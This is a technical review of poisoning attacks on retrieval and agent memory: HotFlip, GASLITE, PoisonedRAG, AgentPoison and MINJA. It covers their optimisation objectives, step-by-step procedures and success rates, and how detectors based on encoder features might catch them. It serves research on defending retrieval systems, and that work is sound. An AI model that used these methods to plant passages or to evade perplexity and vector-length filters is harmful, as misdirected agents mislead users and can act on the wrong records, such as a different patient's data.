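# Detecting poisoned passages in agent memory and retrieval from the features of embedding encoders

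## How agents retrieve text by embedding, and what poisoning changes

A large language model (LLM) cannot by itself access a company's internal files or what a user told it last month. Developers therefore give it a store of text and a retriever, which picks a few passages from the store and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. Many retrievers compare texts by meaning rather than by exact wording. A neural network called an embedding encoder turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers, also called its embedding), and the retriever returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector.

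Corpus poisoning exploits that search. Anyone who can add text to the store can try to write a passage whose vector lands near the questions they want to target, so that the retriever passes it to the model. Defenders can check the text for strange wording or hidden instructions. They can also examine the vectors and internal signals that the encoder produces when it processes the text. This second approach is appealing because a planted passage must get a particular response from the encoder to work. However, that response may not distinguish the passage from legitimate ones, depending on the details of the lookup.

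### From a question to its nearest passages

Much of the work on poisoning starts from the dual encoder, which Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) described in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They trained two networks, E_Q for questions and E_P for passages, each of which outputs a vector of 768 numbers. The relevance of passage p to question q is the dot product of their vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results.

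sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training raises this score for a question and a passage that answers it, relative to the same question and other passages. With one right passage p⁺ and several wrong ones p⁻, training minimises

L = −log [ exp sim(q, p⁺) / ( exp sim(q, p⁺) + Σ exp sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

Nothing in this formula checks whether a passage is true or who wrote it. Any text that scores high counts as relevant.

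Retrieval by embedding can match paraphrases that keyword search misses. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered by a sentence about an actor "portraying the villain Sauron". A dense retriever can match "bad guy" with "villain". On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their retriever put a passage containing the answer among its first 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword-ranking formula.

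The two encoders process questions and passages separately, so an operator can compute all the passage vectors in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues did this for 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. When a question arrives, the system encodes only the question and searches the index for the k nearest passages. This is called top-k retrieval, and k is typically between a handful and a hundred. An attacker's planted passage will be retrieved if it ranks anywhere in the top k.

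Many systems use cosine similarity instead of the raw dot product. Cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only the angle between them counts:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity and dot product are equal when every vector has length 1. OpenAI's encoders return such vectors by default, according to its *Embeddings FAQ*. If an encoder does not normalise its vectors, a passage can also rank higher by dot product because its vector is longer.

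A two-dimensional example shows how poisoning changes the ranking. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker who wants the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" to produce the answer "Tim Cook". Suppose the encoder gave each text just two numbers, and the question came out as (1, 0). A clean passage that names the real chief executive lies at (0.80, 0.60), and a clean passage on the company's history at (0.60, 0.80). All these vectors have length 1, so each passage's cosine with the question is its first number. The cosines are 0.80 and 0.60, which correspond to angles of about 37 and 53 degrees. The attacker then adds a passage at (0.98, 0.199), without changing the clean passages, the encoder or the LLM. Its cosine is 0.98 and its angle about 11 degrees, so it ranks first. With k = 1, the LLM receives only the planted passage. If k is 2, it also receives the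 correct passage, but the history is no longer retrieved.

An attacker cannot choose a vector directly and has to find words that produce it. One way is HotFlip, a search that swaps single tokens (words or pieces of words) where the encoder's gradient predicts that the swap will raise the score. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used a method of this kind to introduce corpus poisoning as a threat to dense retrievers.

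### From the passages to an answer

The system then puts the question and the k retrieved passages into one prompt, and the LLM answers with the passages as context. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the example, the prompt now includes a passage stating that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and the LLM may well repeat the claim.

A poisoned passage must therefore meet two conditions. The retriever must return it for the target question, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition, and it must then lead the LLM to say or do what the attacker wants, which they call the generation condition. These conditions can conflict. A passage that only copied the question would match it closely but give the LLM nothing to answer with. Zou and colleagues avoid the conflict by joining two pieces of text, one written to match the question and one to carry the false answer.

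Many texts can either get retrieved or steer an LLM's answer, but not both. Zhong and colleagues' passages are mostly nonsense, and Zou and colleagues found that they get into the results but fail to make an LLM give a chosen answer. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bare command such as "always refuse to answer" does not generally resemble anyone's question, so the attacker has to add words that make it match. A classifier that reads text has its best chance of detecting the instruction, while the encoder's score depends mainly on the matching words.

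### Memory as a store that keeps changing

An agent is an LLM that plans, calls tools and acts over many steps. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes memory as the ability to persist, organise and selectively recall information across interactions, and counts retrieval-augmented stores as one of five families of mechanism. The lookup is much the same as in RAG, but the contents differ. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that store pairs of a past task and its solution, and that typically use a single encoder for both new queries and stored tasks. The agents studied in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retrieve the k most similar past queries, along with their reasoning, as worked examples for the new task. A poisoned record in such a store can set a bad example that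 the agent then follows, even if the record contains no false statement about the world.

Some agents search by keyword as well as by embedding. OpenClaw, a widely discussed agent, cuts its memory files into chunks, runs a vector search and a BM25 keyword search side by side, and merges the rankings, according to its documentation page *Memory search*. Adding keyword search hinders nonsense passages. When Zhong and colleagues searched with BM25 instead of the encoder under attack, their passages succeeded on 0% of queries. Keyword search is less of an obstacle to an attacker who writes normal, on-topic text. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) open their planted message with a passage full of common topic words ("ache", "symptom" and "treatment" for health) so that it matches by both keyword and vector.

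The larger difference from a fixed corpus lies in how text gets in. An operator can build a document index once and inspect it before use. An agent writes to its memory all the time, often on its own judgement. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways this happens:

- Someone, or some text the agent reads, explicitly tells the agent to remember something.
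- A standing rule in the agent's instructions tells it to save whatever seems relevant.
- The agent summarises a long session into memory when its context fills up or the session ends.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

The instruction determines what the agent stores only in the explicit case; in the others, the model selects it. Stored entries can come from web pages, emails and tool outputs, and according to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way of tracking an entry's source. The agent then treats the entry as its own trusted knowledge in later sessions. A memory attack therefore needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary prompt injection must be present each time it is to have an effect.

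A planted record can lose influence even while it stays in memory, because new entries compete with it for the k places. In Tian and colleagues' tests on finance questions, the retriever returned the planted record for 52.4% of first questions after the injection, but for only 30.2% of questions across the first 50. An agent can also give old notes less weight. OpenClaw has an optional decay that halves a note's weight every 30 days, but it exempts long-lived files such as the main memory file, which would make those files better targets for an attacker.

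Gowda (2026) argues in *MEMSAD* that defences that need the full corpus for offline cleaning do not suit a store that receives entries continuously. A detector for agent memory has to judge each entry as it arrives, using only the clean text and past queries available at that point.

### What the attacker can reach

Gowda sorts memory attacks into three levels of access. With direct writing, the attacker can insert arbitrary entries into the store, as Chen and colleagues assume. With queries only, the attacker uses the agent as an ordinary user would and gets it to write and save harmful records, as in Dong and colleagues' setting. With a single interaction, the attacker can send only one message, as in Tian and colleagues' attack.

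Each setting makes different assumptions, so the settings don't simply run from strong attackers to weak ones. Chen and colleagues' attack needs both a poisoned entry in the store and a trigger phrase in the victim's query. Dong and colleagues' attack needs no trigger but assumes that all users share one memory bank. Tian and colleagues allow the attacker a single message and no knowledge of the encoder, but grant full access to the weights of the LLM that writes the answers. Dash and colleagues don't let the attacker send the agent messages, only leave text on a page or in an email that the agent will process. They put shared memory out of scope because they consider it too generous to the attacker.

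An attacker's knowledge of the encoder is separate from their access to the store. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the encoder's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack on the retriever, as Zou and colleagues define it, the attacker can neither read the retriever's parameters nor query it. White-box access is plausible because many systems run a public encoder that anyone can download.

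### Measuring the attack and the detector

Attack success rates are easy to misread, because the same name covers different events. Three quantities need separating. Retrieval success (ASR-R) is the share of target queries for which the retriever returns a planted passage. Action success (ASR-A) is the share of those retrievals after which the model says or does what the attacker wanted. Their product is the share of all target queries on which the whole attack works:

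ASR-T = ASR-R × ASR-A

Tian and colleagues measured all three on two memory systems. On MemoryOS, the planted record reached the prompt in 46.5% of cases and steered the answer in 76.6% of those, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. On MemGPT, the corresponding figures were 37.2%, 48.6% and 18.1%. Quoting only the 76.6% would make the attack on MemoryOS look more than twice as effective as it was.

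Other papers define success differently. Zhong and colleagues count a retrieval as successful when at least one planted passage is in the top k. Chen and colleagues require every retrieved item to be a planted one, and their end-to-end figure measures actual harm to the agent's environment, such as a collision, rather than the product of retrieval and action success. For one version of their healthcare agent, 98.9% retrieval success and 97.9% action success would multiply to 97%, but the measured end-to-end rate was 58.3%. For one question-answering agent, the product would be 35% but the measured rate was 70.7%, perhaps because partly poisoned retrievals, which their strict criterion excludes, also did damage. The "over 80%" attack success in their abstract corresponds to their average for retrieval; the end-to-end average is about 63%. Dash and colleagues use "attack success" to mean a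 successful write to memory.

Most detectors give each passage a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned passages they flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean passages they flag. Suppose two poisoned passages score 0.98 and 0.70, and three clean ones score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. A threshold of 0.90 flags one poisoned passage and no clean ones (TPR 0.5, FPR 0). A threshold of 0.65 flags both poisoned passages but also one clean one (TPR 1, FPR 0.33).

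AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned passage scores above a random clean one, and computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the poisoned passage scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

A detector with a good AUROC can still be unusable, because poison is rare. In a store of 100,000 passages, ten of them planted, a detector with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01 would find nine of the planted passages but also flag about 1,000 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. For a large store, the TPR at a very low FPR is more useful to an operator than the AUROC.

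### Four places to read an encoder

The data a defender can inspect depends on who runs the encoder. The output vector is available to everyone, including customers of a closed service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2*, for example, lists a default output of 3,072 numbers per input. Defenders can compare these vectors with one another, with past queries or with the rest of the store. Kim and colleagues warn against relying on the vectors alone, because planted passages and good answers both lie close to the query, so a test for closeness may remove passages that users need.

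Hidden activations are the intermediate vectors that the encoder computes, layer by layer. Reading them requires running the model from its weights on one's own hardware, because a service that returns only the final vector does not expose them. Gradients measure how much the similarity score would change if some number inside the encoder changed slightly. Computing them requires the same access, plus a backward pass through the network. Kim and colleagues take gradients with respect to the embeddings of single tokens to find the words responsible for a match. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) takes them with respect to a small fixed set of the encoder's parameters to test how stable the match is.

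Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a dense vector as a few active features out of many. The access required depends on which vectors the autoencoder is trained on. *Xetrieval* (2026) trains its autoencoder on the embeddings of queries and documents, which a customer of a closed encoder could in principle also do. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) trains one for each layer of the retriever, which again requires access to the weights.

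A defender who lacks the weights can use a surrogate, an open encoder that stands in for the closed one, and Yin and colleagues offer a version of their method that does this. But the surrogate is a different network from the one the attacker targeted. Zhong and colleagues found that passages optimised against one encoder succeeded less than 0.5% of the time even against a closely related encoder, so a surrogate might not respond to them. Chen and colleagues' triggers transferred between encoders much better, so a surrogate's usefulness depends on the attack.

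## Passages optimized to match many queries: HotFlip, GASLITE and later attacks

Zhong and colleagues tried to build a few passages that a retriever would return for many questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. Most earlier attacks on search made small edits to an existing passage to raise its ranking for one or a few queries. Their attack only added new passages, which outsiders can do on open sites such as Wikipedia or Reddit. Later researchers made the attack faster and stronger. Each way of building the passages leaves different traces that a detector can look for.

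### The first attack

The attacker has the encoder's weights and a sample Q of the queries they want to target. They look for the passage a with the highest average score across that sample:

a* = argmax_a (1/|Q|) Σ_{q ∈ Q} E_Q(q) · E_P(a)

Text is made of separate tokens, so the attacker can't nudge a passage towards a higher score in small steps. Testing every possible replacement is too slow, since a typical encoder knows about 30,000 tokens. HotFlip, a technique from 2018 for fooling text classifiers, uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist. Each token enters the encoder as a vector e, and the gradient of the score with respect to that vector gives the direction in which to move it to raise the score. To estimate how well a candidate t′ would do in place of the current token t, the attacker multiplies the two:

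estimate(t′) = e_t′ · ∇_{e_t} sim(q, a)

Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). A token with the vector (1, 0) gets an estimate of 0.5 and a token with the vector (0, 1) gets −0.2, so the first is the better candidate. One multiplication ranks the whole vocabulary. The estimate is only a straight-line approximation, however, so the attacker still has to check the best candidates by running the encoder. The full procedure is:

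1. Start from a random passage from the corpus, 50 tokens long.
2. Pick one token position at random and compute the gradient there, averaged over a batch of 64 queries.
3. Keep the 100 tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Put each of them into the passage in turn and measure the real similarity to the queries.
5. Keep the best replacement, and repeat from step 2, for 5,000 steps in all.

That comes to as many as 500,000 trial passages for each finished one.

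A single passage can't be close to every kind of question, so Zhong and colleagues grouped the training queries with k-means, an algorithm that clusters nearby vectors, and built one passage per group. Some relevant words appear among the nonsense. For example, the passage for a group of basketball questions contained "rookie" and "bulls".

They counted an attack as successful on a held-out query if a poisoned passage appeared in the first 20 results. One passage succeeded on 84.2% of Natural Questions queries against Contriever, an encoder trained without labelled pairs of questions and answers. Encoders trained on labelled pairs were more resistant. Fifty passages succeeded on 18.8% of queries against Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever and on 34.3% against ANCE. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on more than 50% of queries against every single-vector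 encoder they tested.

The passages also worked on other subjects. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions to attack Contriever succeeded on 94.1% of questions in a financial dataset. To make the passages carry a message, Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy claim at the start and optimised only the rest, which lowered the success rate to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten.

### Faster searches and more natural wording

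Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reran the attack in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) and got broadly the same results, with some large exceptions. For a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO (a collection of web search queries and 8.8 million passages), the original paper reported 0.5% success on Natural Questions with one passage. Li and colleagues got 48.4% and suspect the original figure is a typo. Against Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, the reproduced attack had 7.0% success with 50 passages, compared with the published 18.8%.

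They also cut the time to build a passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. The original code computed a gradient for every pair of query and passage. The average of a passage's dot products with many queries equals its dot product with the average query vector, so the search can compute that average once and optimize the passage toward it. The faster search worked about as well, though with a single passage its success depended heavily on the random starting text.

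Real users' queries can be hard to get, so Li and colleagues tried clustering the corpus instead and targeting the average passage in each cluster. Planting passages equal to 0.01% of the corpus, about one passage in the smaller of their two collections and six in the larger, achieved over 80% success against both versions of Contriever. The attack had minimal effect on Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever or on Dragon+, a newer encoder.

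Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, dropped token swapping altogether. Their attack starts from an existing document and tries to produce different text with nearly the same embedding, which should then rank for the same questions. It needs two extra networks. A reconstruction network learns to turn the encoder's token-level vectors back into words, and gets about 99% of tokens right. A small perturbation network, trained afresh for each document, then alters those vectors so as to minimise

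L = MSE − min(CE, 5)

MSE is the mean squared distance between the original and altered vectors. CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the reconstructed words differ more from the originals. The cap of 5 prevents training from increasing the difference in wording indefinitely at the expense of keeping the vectors close.

Against the encoder SimLM, documents from the attack by Li, Lupart and colleagues reached the first ten results for fewer queries than HotFlip's on all six datasets (49.0% against 77.3% on Natural Questions), so their description of the two attacks as comparably effective is a little generous. Their attack is faster, taking about two minutes per document instead of ten, and its text has a much lower average perplexity (231, against 8,022 for HotFlip). The text is still nonsense to a human reader, which is deliberate because the attack aims to fill search results with useless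 documents. An attacker who wants an LLM to repeat a particular false answer would need more than this method.

### GASLITE

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) built passages that open with a fixed message chosen by the attacker. The search may change only the 100 tokens after the message, called the trigger. The target is again the average vector of the sample queries. When the attacker can insert more than one passage, they split the queries into clusters and attack each cluster separately. Finding the best split is NP-hard, so they use k-means instead.

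GASLITE's search improves on HotFlip in several ways. It averages the gradient over 50 variants of the trigger, each with one token changed at random, which makes the estimates more reliable. It then uses that averaged gradient to revise 20 positions, testing up to 128 candidates at each. It also discards any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back. This check matters because an attacker submits text, which the encoder may split into tokens other than those the attacker optimised. Zhong and colleagues' threat model instead lets the attacker control the tokens directly. In a test on queries about Harry Potter, removing the check lowered GASLITE's success from 84.6% to 74.4%, and removing the gradient averaging lowered it to 71.2%.

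When GASLITE targeted a single known query, its passage ranked first every time, on all nine encoders. In a more realistic test, the attacker targets queries on a topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, including vaccines, mortgages and the iPhone, gave the attacker half of the MS MARCO queries on each, and measured success on the other half. They also ran a general attack on all kinds of queries with 100 passages. The table gives the share of held-out queries for which a planted passage ranked in the top ten.

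| Encoder | Similarity | One topic, 1 passage | One topic, 10 passages | All queries, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
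| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Ten passages are about 0.0001% of this corpus. On E5, a single passage built with Zhong and colleagues' method and carrying the same message reached 17.4% of topic queries, compared with 42.6% for GASLITE.

These figures measure only retrieval. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested the effect on answers. They inserted the ten Harry Potter passages they had made for MiniLM at random places in the first book of the series, then loaded all seven books into OpenWebUI, a popular chat application. The application split the text into chunks by its own rules, often mixing planted and genuine text. Its retriever still returned planted material for 65% of 20 test questions, and the LLM's answers were negative about Harry Potter for 35%. When the message was inserted without a trigger,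 these rates were 5% and 0%.

### Why some encoders are easier to attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif report that the differences between encoders correlate with the similarity measure, the shape of the embedding space and the range of queries under attack. They leave the causes to later work.

The argument about the similarity measure depends on the advantage a dot product gives to longer vectors. In the earlier example, the question is at (1, 0) and the correct passage at (0.80, 0.60) scores 0.80. A planted passage at (1.5, 2.6) points 60 degrees away from the question but scores 1.5 because its vector is three units long. It also scores 2.6 on an unrelated question at (0, 1). Cosine similarity removes this advantage and gives the planted passage only 0.5 on the first question.

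Attacks on Contriever rely heavily on vector length. In Li and colleagues' attacks without queries, planted passages had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal ones. On Dragon+, which also uses the dot product, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, and the attack mostly failed. Encoders that use the dot product therefore differ greatly in how much they let an attacker gain from longer vectors. In the table, Arctic and E5 were easier to attack with one passage than ANCE and mMPNet, even though Arctic and E5 use cosine and the other two don't. mMPNet and aMPNet are easier to compare because they share a base model. mMPNet, which uses the dot product, was about five times as vulnerable to a single passage as aMPNet, although the two also differ in how they combine token vectors.

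Among the cosine encoders, the shape of the space seems to matter more. Many encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a cosine well above zero. On E5, which has this property, an arbitrary toxic statement had an average cosine of 0.685 with unrelated search queries, compared with 0.016 on MiniLM. A passage near the centre of crowded queries is close to many of them at once, so an attacker needs fewer passages. This fits the results for one passage, which were 42.6% on E5 and 12.4% on MiniLM.

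The range of target queries has a similar effect. Questions on one topic occupy a small region of the embedding space, and one passage can cover much of it. Questions on everything from finance to art are spread out, and even 100 passages reached fewer than 20% of them on seven of the nine encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif also suggest that encoders are more vulnerable on queries unlike their training data, since Contriever is the only one of the nine not trained on MS MARCO. This can explain only a small part of the results for topic attacks, because the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO did almost as badly.

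Earlier work usually tested attacks on Contriever. Success rates measured on it overstate the danger to other encoders, and a detector tuned on these attacks may rely on vector lengths that an attack on a cosine encoder does not need to produce.

### Encoders built on large language models

Most of the encoders above are small, with about 110 million parameters, but many of the leading encoders are now adapted LLMs. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran the faster HotFlip attack with 50 passages against six LLM-based encoders and two older ones. Success again meant reaching the first 20 results.

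The LLM-based encoders were generally much harder to poison. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 94.8% of queries for Contriever, 5.2% for Qwen3 and 0% for GTE, which also stayed at 0% on the other two datasets. Other LLM-based encoders were more vulnerable, particularly on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The attack succeeded on 43.8% of HotpotQA queries for Linq. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were harder to poison, with success on HotpotQA falling from 25.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for the one with 8 billion.

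The figures are low partly because HotFlip is weaker than GASLITE and was aimed at a broad set of queries, which is the hardest case for an attacker. When Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked three newer encoders, two of them built on LLMs, GASLITE reached the top ten results every time it targeted a single known question. On topic attacks, the small Qwen3 model was about as vulnerable as the average older encoder. These experiments don't show that GTE's 0% would hold against GASLITE or an attack on one topic.

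The 2026 study also tested the idea about anisotropy. On MS MARCO, the average cosine similarity between random passages correlated with poisoning success at r = 0.91. However, this correlation covers only seven encoders, because Li and colleagues excluded Contriever due to its vector lengths. Four of the seven had success rates below 1% and the other three had rates between 6% and 10%, so the correlation mostly reflects a gap between two small groups. The study does not report a comparable link to poisoning on the other two datasets.

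A direct test would spread out the embeddings and see whether attacks become harder. Li and colleagues did the first part by retraining the small Qwen3 model with a penalty on crowding, which cut its average cosine on a financial dataset from 0.801 to 0.139 without hurting retrieval. The new model was no more robust than before to misspelled and reworded queries. They did not test it on poisoned passages, so whether spreading out the embeddings would protect against poisoning remains an open question.

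### PoisonedRAG's shortcut

HotFlip passages rarely work on encoders other than the one they were built for. In the 2026 study, passages built for one encoder and tested on another succeeded on less than 1% of queries for every pair of encoders. The documents made by Li, Lupart and colleagues transferred better than HotFlip's on most datasets, but an attacker still needs some encoder's weights to make them.

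The black-box form of PoisonedRAG (Zou et al.) doesn't need an encoder. The attacker copies the target question in front of the false passage so that the combined text matches the question. In the white-box form, the attacker uses HotFlip to improve the matching text and leaves the false passage unchanged.

Copying a question into a passage works because a text that contains a question usually gets a vector close to the question's own. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a harder case by attaching the question to an unrelated toxic statement. The statement alone never reached the top ten results, but with the question attached it did for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the encoder. PoisonedRAG's false passages are on the same subject as the question, which should make them even easier to retrieve.

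Copying rarely works for queries other than the ones copied. Ben-Tov and Sharif filled the trigger with sample queries on a topic, and it failed on other queries about the same topic for every encoder except Contriever. Gradients add little if an attacker can guess the exact question, but they work much better than copying for covering a whole subject.

### Traces in the text and in the encoder

Token swapping produces visibly unnatural text. Zhong and colleagues found that the language model GPT-2 could separate their passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly by the probability it assigned to the words. A filter on perplexity, which is high when a model assigns text low probability, also catches ordinary GASLITE passages. But Ben-Tov and Sharif got around the filter when attacking E5, either by adding a penalty for high perplexity to the objective or simply by shortening the trigger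 to ten tokens. Both variants kept most of the attack's success. The documents made by Li, Lupart and colleagues have near-normal perplexity without any such penalty.

With Contriever encoders, a limit on vector length is harder for an attacker to evade than a check on the text. Zhong and colleagues capped the length of Contriever passage vectors at 1.75. The success of 50 planted passages, which were not designed to evade the cap, fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, and normal retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Ben-Tov and Sharif designed an attack to evade a filter that removes any passage whose vector is longer than the longest clean one. On Contriever-MS it reached 9.6% of topic queries, while the unrestricted attack reached nearly all of them. Limiting length is of little use with a cosine encoder, because vector length doesn't affect the similarity score.

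In a cosine encoder, the remaining evidence of an attack is the position of the passage's embedding. A GASLITE passage aimed at one question can be closer to it than real answers are. In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's examples on E5, the planted passage had a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the question, compared with 0.905 for the best genuine passage. A passage aimed at a topic is fairly close to many questions, so it may be a hub. The attack by Li, Lupart and colleagues should leave two documents with nearly the same vector but few words in common, though they did not test whether a defender could use this pattern.

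PoisonedRAG's black-box passages have far fewer detectable traces because they are fluent and not optimized against the encoder. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on E5, attaching the question to the passage gave an average cosine similarity of 0.881, about the same as the best genuine passages in their examples. The clearest trace is in the text, which opens with the question the attacker expects a user to ask.

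## Planting entries in an agent's memory: AgentPoison, MINJA and their successors

Corpus poisoning moves a passage's embedding closer to those of users' questions. AgentPoison, the attack by Chen and colleagues, also moves the embeddings of the questions. The attacker plants a few records in an agent's memory and gets a short trigger phrase into the victim's query, which shifts the query's embedding into a region that contains almost nothing but the planted records. Other attacks use no trigger and get the agent to store text that looks like any other memory. The two approaches leave very different evidence in the embeddings.

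### AgentPoison's private region

In each planted record, the key is an ordinary query with the trigger added, and the value is an example of the harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. The encoder embeds only the key. When a new query contains the trigger, the planted keys are the most similar to it, so the agent retrieves their values and treats them as examples to follow.

To find a trigger x, Chen and colleagues minimise L_uni + λ L_cpt, where

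L_uni = −(1 / (N·|Q|)) Σ_n Σ_j ‖E(q_j ⊕ x) − c_n‖

L_cpt = (1 / |Q|) Σ_j ‖E(q_j ⊕ x) − ē(x)‖

Here q_j ⊕ x is a sample query with the trigger inserted, c_n is the centre of one of N clusters of clean records, and ē(x) is the average embedding of the triggered queries. The uniqueness loss L_uni falls as triggered queries move away from the clean records, and the compactness loss L_cpt falls as the queries move closer to one another.

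Suppose two clean records lie at 0 and 40 degrees on a circle, and a planted record lies at 102 degrees. Without the trigger, a user's query lies at 35 degrees, where its cosine with the planted record is only 0.39. It retrieves the clean record at 40 degrees, and the agent behaves normally. The trigger moves the query to 100 degrees, where its cosine is 0.999 with the planted record and 0.50 with the nearest clean record, so it retrieves the planted record.

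The search swaps tokens in much the same way as HotFlip. It favours tokens that read naturally in context and drops those that make the LLM less likely to take the harmful action.

Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among a driving agent's 23,000, four among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and two among a healthcare agent's 700 records. The triggers were two to six tokens long. The LLM produced the target action in 59.4% of successful retrievals, and accuracy on queries without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point. Retrieval success still averaged 62.0% with a single planted record.

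These results depend heavily on the unusual position. Without the uniqueness loss, retrieval success fell from 80.0% to 57.4% for the driving agent and from 65.5% to 25.5% for the question-answering agent.

### MINJA and the agent's own reasoning

AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the store. MINJA, by Dong and colleagues, needs only the chat window. The attacker picks a victim term, such as the ID of patient A, and a target term, such as the ID of patient B. The aim is for the agent to fetch B's data whenever someone asks about A. The attack proceeds in stages:

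1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data now sits under patient B.
2. The agent accepts the note, starts its reasoning with a "bridging step" that repeats the claim, and fetches B's data. It saves the question and the reasoning as a record.
3. The attacker asks again with the last part of the note removed. The agent retrieves the earlier records as examples and reproduces the bridging step.
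4. After several rounds the note is gone. The latest record pairs a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B.

Dong and colleagues tried this on a shopping agent, a healthcare agent and a question-answering agent. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the reasoning the attacker wanted, which they count as injection success. Later questions about the victim term led to the malicious reasoning 76.8% of the time on average, ranging from 57.0% on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to 98.9% on the shopping agent running GPT-4o.

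The memories in these tests were small. They started with four records or none, and the agent then received 10 or 15 attack queries mixed with 30 or 50 ordinary ones. An agent in daily use would have far more legitimate records in memory.

### Dilution by legitimate memories

Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary queries. On MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9% with 25 ordinary queries to 31.1% with 100. On eICU, another hospital database, it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on the shopping agent it hardly changed. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar across patients, so records about other patients are retrieved instead of the planted ones.

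Far fewer legitimate records can have a larger effect if they concern the victim. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) attacked a healthcare agent with 50 different wordings of the note. When the memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the agent started with six legitimate records, two of which were correctly answered questions about the same patient, success fell to under 7% with GPT-4o-mini and 0% with Llama-3.1-8B. In Dong and colleagues' test, the ordinary queries never mentioned the victim term.

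The attack partly recovered when the agent retrieved ten records per query instead of three and the number of attack queries doubled, with success rising to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama. The six initial records and four from the attack add up to ten, so the agent may have been reading nearly its whole memory. Even then, the correct examples seem to have helped it resist the planted ones.

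This experiment used only one pair of patients and one test question. The agent compared queries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The planted queries still contained a note, and the added length puts them at a disadvantage on that measure. An embedding search could rank them differently.

Gowda tested AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM on a larger store of 1,000 synthetic entries, such as reminders, calendar events and user preferences. InjecMEM, by Tian and colleagues, is a single-message attack that relies on common topic words. The agent retrieved five entries per query by embedding, and Gowda counted a success if at least one was planted. For the action rates, Gowda first used estimates from the original papers and then measured text replies from GPT-4o-mini.

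| Attack | Planted entries | Retrieval success | Action success, estimated | Action success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 5 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| MINJA | 10 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| InjecMEM | 15 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

AgentPoison's perfect score depends on including the trigger in the test queries. Earlier reproductions used plain queries and got a retrieval success of 0.25. Gowda added the trigger, as Chen and colleagues' procedure specifies, and the typical cosine with the planted entries rose from about 0.45 to 0.78. Because AgentPoison is meant to leave plain queries unaffected, the 0.25 figure measures, if anything, how often planted entries are retrieved when the attacker would prefer them hidden, rather than how well the attack works.

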